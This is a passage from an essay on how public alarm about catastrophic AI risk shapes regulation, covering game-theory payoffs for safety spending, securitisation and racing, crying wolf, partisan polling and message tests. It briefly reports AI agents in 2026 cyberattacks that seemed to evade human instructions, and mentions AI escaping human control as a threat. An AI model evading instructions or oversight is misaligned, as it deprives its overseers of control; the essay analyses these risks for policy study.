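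People also care a great deal about eliminating a risk entirely. According to Sunstein, they are far more enthusiastic about cutting a risk from 0.01 to zero than from 0.04 to 0.03, although the two cuts are equal in size. This preference would favour a complete ban on some minor use of AI, after which a politician can announce that the danger has passed, over a partial reduction in the danger from frontier models.

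Neglecting probability is not obviously a mistake in the case of AI, however. The experiments gave people exact chances, whereas informed researchers' estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe have differed as widely as 5% and 50%. Sunstein accepted that when nobody can assign probabilities, people might do well to focus on the worst case. That could justify strong concern, but it would give no basis for choosing which systems to restrict. He also expected people to pay more attention to probability once they notice what they lose by ignoring it, and cited a study in which frequent travellers were less willing to accept airport delays for a small gain in safety. Voters rarely notice such a loss when they support restricting a product they don't use.

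### Politicians and allies

Politicians have their own reasons to prefer visible remedies. Carey could show voters the families he had moved, whereas a politician who helps prevent a catastrophe has no such evidence to show. Politicians also have reason to avoid visible costs. In the forum discussion of Grace's essay on slowing AI, one contributor pointed out that majority support for expensive programmes can collapse when a pollster mentions the taxes needed to fund them. A politician who suspects that support for AI safety is equally fragile will look for a measure whose costs voters won't notice, or one whose costs fall on a company they already dislike.

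People who worry about catastrophic risk are also too few to get laws passed alone, and their likely allies have other complaints. A second contributor thought privacy campaigners would make good partners, since the more serious ones ought to want a ban on training AI with data that people have produced. The first disagreed, expecting a privacy movement to ask for something like the European Union's privacy rules. It would be unlikely to ask for a limit on how much computing hardware a developer can use for one model, because legislators would not see how that protected privacy. A developer could also address the privacy complaint by training on text written by other AI systems, or on data that users had handed over under its terms of service, and still build something just as dangerous.

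The privacy movement's record gives this case some support. A man who had done some campaigning for internet privacy in the 1990s and had followed the field since reported that the movement had so far failed to stop companies and governments from collecting everyone's data, but had done better at limiting how they could use it. If opposition to AI goes the same way, hospitals and banks will face strict rules on using AI while the laboratories keep making it more powerful. Some in the discussion saw a precedent in nuclear energy, where they said opposition had held back power stations much more than bombs.

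Alliances can also change what campaigners believe. Another contributor noticed that the arguments that won the most support for slowing AI, about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation, would apply equally to many technologies that threaten nobody's survival. He thought an alliance with the people making these arguments was probably still worthwhile. But he was drawn to the arguments himself, and found it hard to work with allies without coming to share their views.

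### Which companies the limits bind

A restriction can cover the right activity but apply to the wrong companies. Rohin Shah, the researcher who had put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, made this objection after reading a draft of Grace's essay. If campaigners win public support and the public calls for limits on the computing power of AGI companies, those limits might apply to the companies that have AGI safety teams and say openly what they are trying to build. The limits might leave out companies that doubt AGI or its dangers are real and say they are only building powerful AI tools, even if their systems are equally capable.

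Broad alarm could lead to laws that mainly target companies that are open about the risks of their models. A law has to define which companies it covers, and the simplest way is to rely on what companies say about themselves. A laboratory that publishes warnings about its own models gives legislators much of the evidence they need to regulate it. It will also find it awkward to argue in court that the danger is imaginary, while a company that has always denied the danger can dispute every clause.

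Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, adds that a developer who does not believe in the risk may race regardless of what others do, and may not even want everyone to slow down. (He works at Anthropic, one of the laboratories that acknowledge the risk, but writes for himself.) The earlier game gives the same result. A laboratory with b = 0.02 expects to lose 4 if both laboratories skip safety measures and 10 if both take them, so it would oppose a rule requiring both to take them, while a more worried rival would support it.

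Shah's objection applies most clearly to voluntary promises, to pressure from staff and investors, and to laws that depend on what a company says it is doing. It applies less to rules about things inspectors can measure. A limit on the computing power used for a single model covers a toolmaker as well as a self-declared AGI company. Carlsmith thinks it reasonable to go further and treat frontier AI like commercial aviation, with a neutral body certifying that a company meets clear safety standards before it proceeds. Companies will still look for ways around any limit. When the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China, Nvidia responded with the A800, a modified version of its A100 chip that complied with the letter of the rules. But measurable rules at least start out covering everyone. Broadly alarmed voters have not asked specifically for measurable rules, so they may not notice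 if they get laws that rely on companies' own descriptions of their work instead.

### A penalty on the careful laboratory

With the earlier numbers (an advantage a of 20, a safety cost c of 10 and qL = 100), a laboratory pays for safety unprompted only if its belief b is at least 0.30. Now suppose that public pressure adds a penalty f that falls only on a laboratory that pays for safety. The condition for paying becomes

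bqL ≥ a + c + f

and with f = 10 the threshold rises to 0.40. A laboratory at b = 0.35 used to pay, because skipping gained it 30 and cost it 35. With the penalty, skipping gains it 40, so it stops paying. The table shows its payoffs.

| | Rival pays for safety | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory pays, no penalty | −10 | −65 |
| Laboratory pays, penalty of 10 | −20 | −75 |
| Laboratory skips | −15 | −70 |

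If both laboratories are at 0.35, both pay when there is no penalty, and each ends up with −10. With the penalty, both skip and each ends up with −70. Neither ever pays the fine of 10, so anyone who counted only fines would think the penalty harmless. If the rival is a sceptic who always skips, the penalty makes the careful laboratory skip too, which doubles the chance of a catastrophe.

This can happen only if a laboratory can escape the penalty by giving up its safety measures. Shah's example comes close to such a law, though hardly anyone would write one on purpose. If limits apply in practice to companies with AGI safety teams, a company can avoid them by closing the team and calling its model a tool. Bad publicity can have a similar effect. A laboratory that tests its model for dangerous behaviour and publishes the results may get worse headlines than one that never ran the test.

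A penalty that falls on both laboratories alike, whether or not they pay for safety, doesn't change which choice is better for either of them, because it lowers every figure in the table by the same amount. This result depends on safety being a yes-or-no decision with a fixed cost. In the model used in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, developers spend on both safety and performance, and the price of computing power changes for all of them. If the developers are identical, cheaper computing power makes AI safer only when a uniform increase in spending raises safety relative to performance. If safety work needs a growing share of computing power as models improve, making that power more expensive is likely to help. Even a charge on the whole industry could therefore help or harm safety, depending on how safety research scales.

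### Persuaded by weak arguments

Another participant in the discussion of Grace's essay doubted that the public would choose better targets as it learned more about AI. He thought the basic argument, that it seems unsafe to build something far smarter than we are, was simple and good. But people also come to believe that aliens visit Earth or that lottery tickets are worth buying. He suspected that many people who accept the argument only start saying they believe it. He thought others do change their minds, but for reasons that could just as easily have convinced them of something false, and that they end up with a poor understanding of the threat. This worried him because he saw many more ways to make the situation worse than to make it better.

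One of the contributor's examples was the founding of OpenAI. Elon Musk, one of the founders, took the misuse of AI seriously and concluded that the best defence was to let as many people as possible have it, so that no small group could dominate the rest. As the contributor understood it, the founders at first hoped to give AGI away to everyone. That might stop a single company or dictator from using AI to seize power, but it would be a disastrous response to the danger of the AI itself getting out of control. This is an odd example to use against the public, though, because Musk is not an average voter, and the contributor conceded that people in his own circle had made plenty of big mistakes while trying to reduce the risk.

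The contributor who doubted the value of privacy campaigners thought the opinion of scientists and policymakers matters most. If they agreed that the risk was high, governments could spend tens of billions of dollars studying the inner workings of AI models, much as they already subsidise chip factories. If they regard the public's fears as confused and politically weak, they will focus on economic growth and national security instead. He recalled that President Obama, near the end of his term, had asked his scientific advisers about *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and concluded that the threat was not immediate enough to need attention.

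### Whether crude obstruction is enough

Grace did not accept the worry that vague public fear would lead to useless remedies, because she thought slowing a technology takes much less knowledge than building it. Opponents of genetic engineering, for example, held it back without knowing how it works. She therefore tentatively expected that efforts to slow things near AI would slow AI itself, even if campaigners aimed them poorly.

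She also thought people overrate the economic forces that push technology forward. Around 1930, bacterial infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Alexander Fleming had noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. If small obstacles could delay something as valuable as penicillin by a decade, a hostile public might well delay AI. A frontier laboratory needs chips, electricity, buildings, investors and permission to sell its products, and trouble with any of these can hold up the rest. Even a restriction on chatbots reduces the revenue that pays for training.

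How much this slows a laboratory depends on how closely the restricted product is tied to training frontier models. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months as algorithms improve. Suppose a chatbot law cuts a laboratory's computing power for training by 10%, and that this power would otherwise have stayed constant. Better algorithms would make up the loss in about five weeks, or in about eight months if the law cut computing power by half. These figures assume research on algorithms continues at the same speed. Carlsmith expects it to slow if researchers have less computing power for experiments, though AI systems that do some of the research could speed it up again. The chatbot law would slow training even less if investors or a government were willing to pay for the training without expecting sales soon.

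Obstruction may also redirect research. One reader of Grace's essay guessed, without much confidence, that a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million would bring AGI slightly closer, because talented people would switch from building larger models to looking for better algorithms.

Grace's argument is about how fast the whole field moves, while Shah's objection is about which laboratories lead it. A clumsy law might slow a careful laboratory by 40% and a careless one not at all, for an average of 20%. Grace would be right that the field had slowed, but the world might still be in more danger because the careless laboratory had gained ground.

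Slowing all AI development can also waste the time it gains. Carlsmith sees the main purpose of restraint as giving researchers time for alignment work, much of which requires experiments on actual AI systems. A crude ban that kept safety researchers away from advanced models would give them more time but limit the experiments they could run. He also lists poorly designed restraint among the things that could cause a political backlash without improving safety.

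One critic noted that Grace's essay also argues that campaigners aren't Luddites, because they reject one terrible technology and welcome good ones. Broad obstruction makes that harder to argue, because it stops good technologies too and gives people fair reasons to resist the campaign. The critic thought broad obstruction might still be worthwhile. A narrow campaign avoids the problem, but campaigners then have to say which research is dangerous, and ambitious researchers may take that as a hint about where to look. The critic thought this had already happened with AGI.

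Crude pressure should do the most good when it falls on something that every frontier developer needs and none can easily replace. The most advanced chips fit this description because making them depends heavily on a few companies, such as ASML, which makes the machines that print them, and TSMC, which manufactures them. Most voters probably never think about either company. They are more likely to notice a data centre, which frontier developers also need, but a town that blocks one may only get it built somewhere else.

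## The case that alarm speeds a race, comes too early or goes too far

A badly aimed restriction leaves the most dangerous systems running, but it rarely makes them arrive sooner. Alarm might speed up their development if it convinces a government that a rival state is about to build AI that would give it a decisive advantage.

### A government that is half awake

In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Futerman (2024) explains that before a government securitises an issue, someone with authority has to declare that it threatens survival, and an audience has to agree. Securitisation therefore depends partly on what people agree to call a threat. Futerman gives the example of a coal power plant near a border whose smoke kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb the plant, but if the first country fired a missile that killed five people, bombing the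 launch site would be an obvious option.

The declaration also has to name who is in danger. If AI threatens humanity, restraint and cooperation make sense, but if a rival's AI threatens the nation, the usual response is to build more AI faster. Futerman relied on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who had studied ten possible threats to humanity, including atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. The great powers had at least partial success with the ozone hole and biological weapons. Where they failed to act together, Sears found that arguments about national survival had prevailed over those about human survival. Futerman feared another failure because of *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, urged the United States to reach superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before China. By Futerman's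 count, Aschenbrenner wrote "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times.

In 2025 Futerman developed this into what he called a "valley of doom". He ranks governments by how awake they are, meaning roughly whether they believe superintelligence is possible, give it priority and expect whoever builds it first to gain a decisive advantage. A sleepy government treats AI as one more industry and may well regulate it. A fully awake government understands that an uncontrolled AI could destroy the country that built it, so it has reason to stop. A government in between understands the advantage but not this danger, so it sees China as the threat and races against it.

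Futerman describes three routes to slower development. In the first, general worries, above all about jobs, build up until supporting AI companies becomes politically damaging. Similar coalitions have slowed gene editing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops in Europe. This route works only until AI becomes a matter of national survival, and the resulting laws may cover public deployment but not internal use. The second route is fear of extinction itself. Britain took a modest version of it when it set up its AI Safety Institute, but a treaty with China would require a government much more alert to the danger. The third route, and the only one left in the valley, depends on national security officials concluding that superintelligence would endanger the state whoever built it, or that rivals would sabotage any project that came close. Futerman co-wrote a paper making this kind of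 argument, but he considers the route fragile because it fails if a country thinks it can hide its data centres under a mountain, or doubts that its rival would risk a war.

Whether campaigners should wake a government then depends on how safe the world is while governments sleep, and on how likely a campaign is to get them all the way across. Futerman puts no numbers on this. Suppose humanity has a 60% chance of avoiding catastrophe under a sleepy government, 40% under a half-awake one and 90% under one that fully understands. A campaign that gets across with probability p, and otherwise leaves the government in the valley, gives a chance of

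0.9p + 0.4(1 − p)

which exceeds 60% only if p is above 0.4. If the sleepy world offers just 45%, the campaign is worth running whenever p is above 0.1. People who are already gloomy about the present course should therefore worry less about the valley.

A warning shot could quickly change a government's position, but Futerman thinks it helps only if people blame the AI. If they blame terrorists, China or sloppy engineers, those who want to go faster will answer that good AI is the only defence against bad AI. The incident has to make people who half believe in the risk feel it, even if it isn't good evidence that AI could cause extinction. He thinks people have often reacted to nuclear accidents far more strongly than the danger justified, and that the same could happen with AI. Everyone will spend the first days and weeks arguing about what the incident means, so he wants campaigners to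 prepare the public beforehand and have good speakers ready.

The events of 2026 offer a partial test. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgians want government to regulate AI; most oppose data centers* (2026) reports that prominent AI companies have disclosed cyberattacks by AI agents that seemed to evade human instructions. That is close to the kind of incident Futerman wanted, with no foreign enemy to blame. President Trump still gave competition with China as his reason for not slowing down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

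Futerman's main historical example is the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. An earlier version, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, and it depended on Soviet cooperation, according to a history published by Los Alamos National Laboratory. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay on lessons for AI, describes the final offer as intrusive inspections in return for a "pinky promise" that the United States would eventually give up its own bombs. The two sides haggled until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. In Futerman's reading, governments knew how dangerous the weapons were and put national security first anyway.

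The atomic example doesn't fit the valley well. By 1946 governments had seen what happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so if great awareness makes them safer, they should already have reached the far side. One possible explanation is that the bomb did not endanger the country that held it, while an AI that nobody can control would. A government that fully understood AI would then have a selfish reason to stop, which Truman and Stalin lacked. It is also possible that nobody was very committed to the plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the years from 1944 to 1951, finds that radical schemes for control can win broad support, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". Governments might likewise endorse an agreement on AI while preparing for it to fail. Futerman admits that being "awake" is a confused idea that combines several factors.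 The atomic case suggests that whom a government thinks it needs protection from matters more than how seriously it takes the technology.

One sign that a country is in the valley is that national security officials make the decisions about AI. Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* treats securitisation as a spectrum, with the Manhattan Project near one end, energy production in the middle and the internet towards the other. AI moves towards the Manhattan Project end when decisions about building, spreading or using it pass from companies and civilian officials to the national security establishment. Another sign would be officials who concede that AI might escape control and then cite a rival's progress as the reason to hurry. In 2025 Futerman thought the United States was not yet in the valley, because officials in Washington were talking about a general technology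 race and still listened to other concerns. The signs in October 2026 conflict. Trump's argument about China suggests that the country is in the valley, but he also signed a voluntary accord with leading companies under which they police themselves, and a government that thought its survival depended on AI would be very unlikely to leave the decisions to them.

Futerman's argument is weakest where it assumes that campaigners are the ones who draw governments' attention to AI. One reader of his 2024 essay suggested that military and economic incentives might matter at least as much as rhetoric. If so, governments would take notice even if the safety movement stayed quiet, and people like Aschenbrenner would be left to explain what the threat is. Voters also seem less keen to race than governments. In December 2025, 8 in 10 preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress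 to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. For now, public alarm in America mostly works against a race, though a government that has come to treat AI as a national security threat can ignore it.

### Crying wolf

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, worried in 2023 that the campaign had succeeded too soon. He thought AI able to cause extinction was most likely more than ten years away, perhaps more than twenty or thirty, but colleagues outside the field were getting the impression from the news that it was close. He described a scenario for 2028 in which AI has brought many of the promised benefits and a good deal of ordinary harm, but nothing near a catastrophe. The scientists and politicians who signed warnings look silly, as *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 study that warned of economic collapse,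 came to look to many people. Leaders who feel they were fooled are then harder to persuade, just as the most dangerous period is beginning.

If no catastrophe comes, how much trust the warners should lose depends on the probability people heard them give. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the warners are right and that there is no danger at all, and hears them predict a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Five years without a catastrophe should lower the listener's belief in the warners only from 50% to about 47%, since they gave a 90% chance of that outcome. If the listener heard a 90% chance of catastrophe, the same five years should lower that belief to about 9%.

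Ó hÉigeartaigh's advice fits this arithmetic. He wanted campaigners to say plainly that nobody knows when the danger will arrive and it may be decades away, but some choices have to be made now. He also wanted them to stay on good terms with researchers who study everyday harms, because those researchers would probably look right in five years. He thought such early support might prove necessary, and did not call the campaign a mistake.

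One commenter replied that even if the decisive systems were 20 or 30 years away, AI in 2033 would be impressive enough that people would sense more was coming, and few would accuse anyone of crying wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument and thought it plausible to likely. Another reader expected assistants, artificial companions and automated work to keep AI on everyone's mind even if research stalled. A third disagreed with both. He argued that if AI is impressive and useful, people will conclude that it is harmless and accuse those who warned about it of slowing down something wonderful. Otherwise, he expected opposition over jobs and misinformation to restrict deployment but not research.

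The first commenter looks right so far. The Los Angeles Times describes loss of human control as once the stuff of science fiction, but it has become a more pressing concern, and some heads of leading laboratories are asking for a slowdown. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and near misses, had logged more than 260 incidents in 2026 by October. Support has not fallen either. In Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in 2023.

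The scenario could still come true in a weaker form. If companies learn to contain their agents and two quiet years follow, people may decide the problem is solved. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) describes a related danger that doesn't require a failed prediction, in which a pause comes too early, people conclude it was pointless, and they refuse another one when it would help. The paper also lists the case where calls for a pause go unheeded, no catastrophe follows, and the people who warned lose their credibility. The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause was a small test of this last case. The laboratories kept training larger models and there was no catastrophe, but public concern did not fall.

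### Splitting along party lines

A law that restrains AI developers has to outlast the government that passes it, which is difficult if one party hates it. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an essay for AI safety researchers, takes American opinion on climate change as a warning. It cites the political scientist Deborah Lynn Guber, whose 2013 study examined party polarisation over global warming. As the evidence and expert opinion converged, roughly half of the public became more sceptical that humans were causing global warming.

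The essay's explanation is mostly social. People benefit from sharing the beliefs of those around them, so arguments for those beliefs come to mind easily and contrary evidence is unpleasant to think about. Better evidence does little to persuade someone whose friends would dislike the conclusion. The essay therefore advises treating listeners with respect and not overstating one's certainty. Someone who hears that doom is 99% certain will assume the speaker is crazy before hearing the list of assumptions. But the essay also identified an advantage in AI's case, because opinions about it were still weak and did not follow tribal lines.

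This still looked about right in April 2025. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reported that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted strict government regulation of AI. Party had no significant effect after controlling for age, income, education, ideology and other characteristics. But party and ideology are so closely linked in the United States that controlling for ideology can hide much of the effect of party.

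Pew Research Center's figures cover a longer period and show the percentage of each party, including independents who lean towards it, who are more concerned than excited about AI.

| Year | Republicans | Democrats | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45 | 31 | −14 |
| 2022 | 45 | 31 | −14 |
| 2023 | 59 | 46 | −13 |
| 2024 | 55 | 46 | −9 |
| 2025 | 50 | 51 | +1 |
| 2026 | 49 | 56 | +7 |

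Democrats are now more concerned about AI than Republicans, a reversal of the parties' positions in 2023. The gap is half as wide in 2026 as it was in 2021, but comparing only its size in those two years would miss this reversal. The difference between the parties has moved by 20 points since 2023, mostly because concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. Moderates in both parties hardly changed. Another three years at the same rate would put Democrats 27 points ahead, though there is no particular reason to expect the rate to stay the same.

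The gap between the parties also depends heavily on the question. In October 2026 about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast. Among likely voters in Georgia, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found that 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI. The parties were further apart on building more data centres, which 79% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans opposed. But Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) found that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans thought rules should put the public interest before innovation. *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, found that 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans supported a new federal agency to monitor AI.

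For catastrophic risk, the partisan gap that matters most is probably over coordination with other countries, because a limit that binds only American laboratories leaves the others racing. Polls on this seem to conflict. In the Fox News poll, 6 in 10 Democrats wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 6 in 10 Republicans wanted to act independently. But the Program for Public Consultation found large majorities in both parties for an international treaty regulating large-scale AI programs. The wording may explain the difference, since Fox asked people to choose between coordination and independence, while the Program described a treaty and its purpose. If so, opponents of such a treaty could weaken Republican support by presenting it as a choice between coordination and independence.

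Party loyalty may already affect whom people trust to write AI rules. In Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), 36% of voters were confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, compared with 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement.

Still, the climate comparison does not fit well yet. Only 10% of Republicans are more excited than concerned about AI, and majorities in both parties want more regulation. It is also unclear whether alarm caused the recent divergence between the parties. Republican concern began to fall before Trump returned to office, and fell further as his government resisted limits on AI. If voters take their views from party leaders, campaigners cannot prevent a split by making their warnings milder. They would have to win over some prominent Republicans, which takes more publicity.

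### Never building it

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about AI, but in November 2023 he told the British magazine UnHerd that the concern might go too far. He had begun to worry about a "permafrost", in which AI becomes so stigmatised that nobody can say anything good about it and a ban becomes permanent. He thought this unlikely, though less unlikely than a year before. He thought people should be slightly more worried than they were, but doubted that they would stop at the right level, because people follow one another.

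Part of his reasoning is about the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. Suppose advanced AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology each carry a 10% risk of extinction. If humanity meets them one after another, it has a 73% chance of surviving all three. If AI comes first and then protects people from the other two, the chance is 90%. Rushing would make AI riskier, but with these numbers it would still be better for AI to come first as long as its risk stayed below 27%. This assumes that a successful AI would remove the other dangers, and it ignores the possibility that AI makes synthetic biology more dangerous before it makes it safer.

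In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers which kinds of pause are likely to last too long. A leading developer that slows down to take extra precautions will start again once a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, and a tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because no developer anywhere could continue. He also expects a moratorium to be easier to end if officials adopted it for practical reasons than if it came from a political movement that stigmatised the idea of superintelligence.

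The paper also models how long to wait before launching a superintelligent system. In one version, if the initial risk of catastrophe is 20% and safety work lowers it by 10% a year, the best delay is less than two years. If the initial risk is 80%, the best delay is about fifteen years. These models include only the interests of people alive today, who will die of other causes if the wait is long. Anyone who also cares about future generations should accept longer delays, since extinction would mean those generations never live.

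Some people who want AI slowed would not see a long stigma as a failure. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), whose author hoped for a few decades without AI, suggests that a backlash would probably work faster than formal regulation. The backlash it describes is very close to the stampede Bostrom fears.

Most of the replies to Bostrom accepted his premise but disputed the odds. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected several in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*. Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed that never building AGI would be a catastrophe, but he thought underreaction "hugely more likely, and hugely more costly". When asked for a realistic future in which humanity survives, he generally described one where society overreacts a little, because he did not expect anyone to react by exactly the right amount. Mowshowitz put the chance of a permanent halt between 1% and 10%, provided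 that AGI is not too hard to build and civilisation holds together for some decades. He doubted that bans last forever. He also complained about hearing first that nobody can stop AI and then that campaigners might stop it for good.

Recent American behaviour shows little sign of a lasting freeze on AI, or of the kind of aversion people had to poison gas. According to Fox News, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, seven points more than two years earlier. Yet 48% were using it at least monthly, six points more than in June. One Georgia Republican told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that she wanted both the government and the companies to regulate AI, and that she jokingly calls ChatGPT her boyfriend.

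Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, expected society to overreact and underreact at the same time, taking dramatic steps that help little while failing to take simple ones that would help more. Mowshowitz thought Bostrom's "optimal level of concern" depends on how precisely governments can respond. Moderate fear may be enough to get the necessary precautions if they can target their measures, but if they have only blunt ones, people have to be more afraid before anything useful happens.

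## The case for building concern on everyday harms

Some campaigners want more public pressure on AI companies but think warnings about extinction are a poor way to create it. They would instead build concern about lost jobs, children's safety, fraud and damaged relationships, and use it to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed argument for this approach. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to raise public concern about AI, and another works for Blue State, a campaign agency. All three know a lot about persuading people to act, but have a professional interest in concluding that the field needs better campaigns.

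### Why extinction might not move people

Prominent people have warned many times since late 2022 that AI could cause human extinction, but no mass movement has followed. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" were extremely low even at their peak in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement. The Bletchley Park summit, the British government's international meeting on AI safety that November, made little difference. The researchers attribute the weak public response to three features of human psychology.

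One argument for building concern on everyday harms is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defensive, so they cling to what they already believe and play down or reject the message. The evidence for this comes from subjects other than AI. Cancer patients and their relatives are reluctant to talk about dying even with each other, and reminders of death in advertising have made people more resistant to change. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might therefore catch people's attention and then put them off.

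Experiments have found that people also underestimate exponential growth, even when they are highly educated and know about the bias. If an AI ability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in the first year and 512-fold in three. Someone who expects each year to add as much as the first would predict only 22-fold growth over the three years. To that person, a scenario in which AI improves itself until it escapes human control within a few years sounds made up.

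Finally, people engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and the closest comparisons are films about killer robots. But any parent can imagine losing a child. In August 2025 the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and the lawsuit over the chatbot he had been talking to. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped, and searches for "AI regulation", which had been near zero, rose with them.

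The Raine case supports the point about personal connection much better than the point about death. It confronted parents with the death of a child, which many fear more than their own, yet people went looking for the story. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. They also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that moved public opinion despite its subject. They answer that many people then still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, a serious incident could give people a similar memory of AI, and warnings about catastrophe might then work better. The cyberattacks by AI agents in 2026 came after their research.

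### Tests of the messages

In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Jobs came first overall, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds put it fourth.

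This method is good at ranking messages because people can't rate them all highly, but for the same reason it can't show whether any of them works. Even if all 18 messages would have persuaded people to sign a petition, one theme would still have finished last. There were also only three messages per theme, so a single message could greatly affect a theme's score. The mental health theme scored below zero because of one message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have averaged zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best about as often as worst.

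Jobs may also be a weaker theme than the ranking suggests. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their work but rarely connected the threat to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores. In Seismic's earlier survey of five countries, 69% of parents worried that their child might form a romantic relationship with an AI.

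A randomised British trial in March 2026 came closer to measuring action. Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, had 3,467 adults read about harms from AI. *Money wins quiet fights but votes win louder ones*, a LessWrong essay by a technology founder, describes the results. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

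The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the index scores each topic relative to the strongest one, so extinction's 14 probably doesn't mean that hardly anyone would act on it. The essay gives the share who signed the petition only for the whole sample. Extinction came last in both the British and American tests, but the top topic differed. Jobs led in the United States but did only moderately well in Britain, where the environment came first. The American test didn't include the environment. Neither result is much evidence about fraud.

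The topic that worries people most may also differ from the one that gets them to act. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) describes research by Social Change Lab in which AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern. In *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund to pay for message experiments, Social Change Lab warned that messages that work in a controlled setting might not mobilise anyone in the real world.

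Talk of extinction can still persuade people who agree to listen. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk about his book at Harvard. He then talked for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments, before taking questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared 89 attendees' answers before and after the event. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine attendees raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 left it unchanged. Nine of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised theirs, and none lowered it. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimate, and none raised it.

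The study had no control group, and the speaker was one of its two authors. About 180 people attended, but half of them are missing from the comparison, including 40 who answered only the first survey. People who have just listened to an hour of argument also know which answer the speaker would like. Above all, the audience had chosen to come and was already convinced, with 93% agreeing beforehand that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. People who avoid the subject did not attend, so the result has little bearing on whether most of the public would avoid it. Kestin and Soares also didn't measure whether anyone later did anything about the risk.

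### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Other critics start from present harms because they consider these more important, or at least better established. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, which investigates how automated systems affect people's rights. They take long-term risks seriously but think that superintelligence gets far too much attention and money.

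Müller and Spielkamp object in part to a calculation that favors preventing extinction over reducing everyday harms. If extinction would prevent a trillion future people from ever living, cutting its probability by one in a million counts as much as saving a million lives, and hardly any measure against biased software or worker exploitation could match that. They argue that the probabilities in such calculations are only opinions, collected by polling experts about something that has never happened. They also think that no benefit elsewhere, however large, can cancel a violation of someone's basic rights.

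Müller and Spielkamp suspect that a focus on superintelligence suits the companies. In their view, a company's profits are safe if superintelligence stays under control, and profits won't matter if it kills everyone. A company can therefore fund research on superintelligence and look responsible without answering for the harm its products do now. Müller and Spielkamp point to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a funder with roots in effective altruism, had directed to AI safety research. They also note that one of its fellowships placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI policy.

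*Nature* had made a similar complaint in a 2023 editorial. According to *Big bang, low bar*, the editors called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and urged people to discuss the risks AI poses today.

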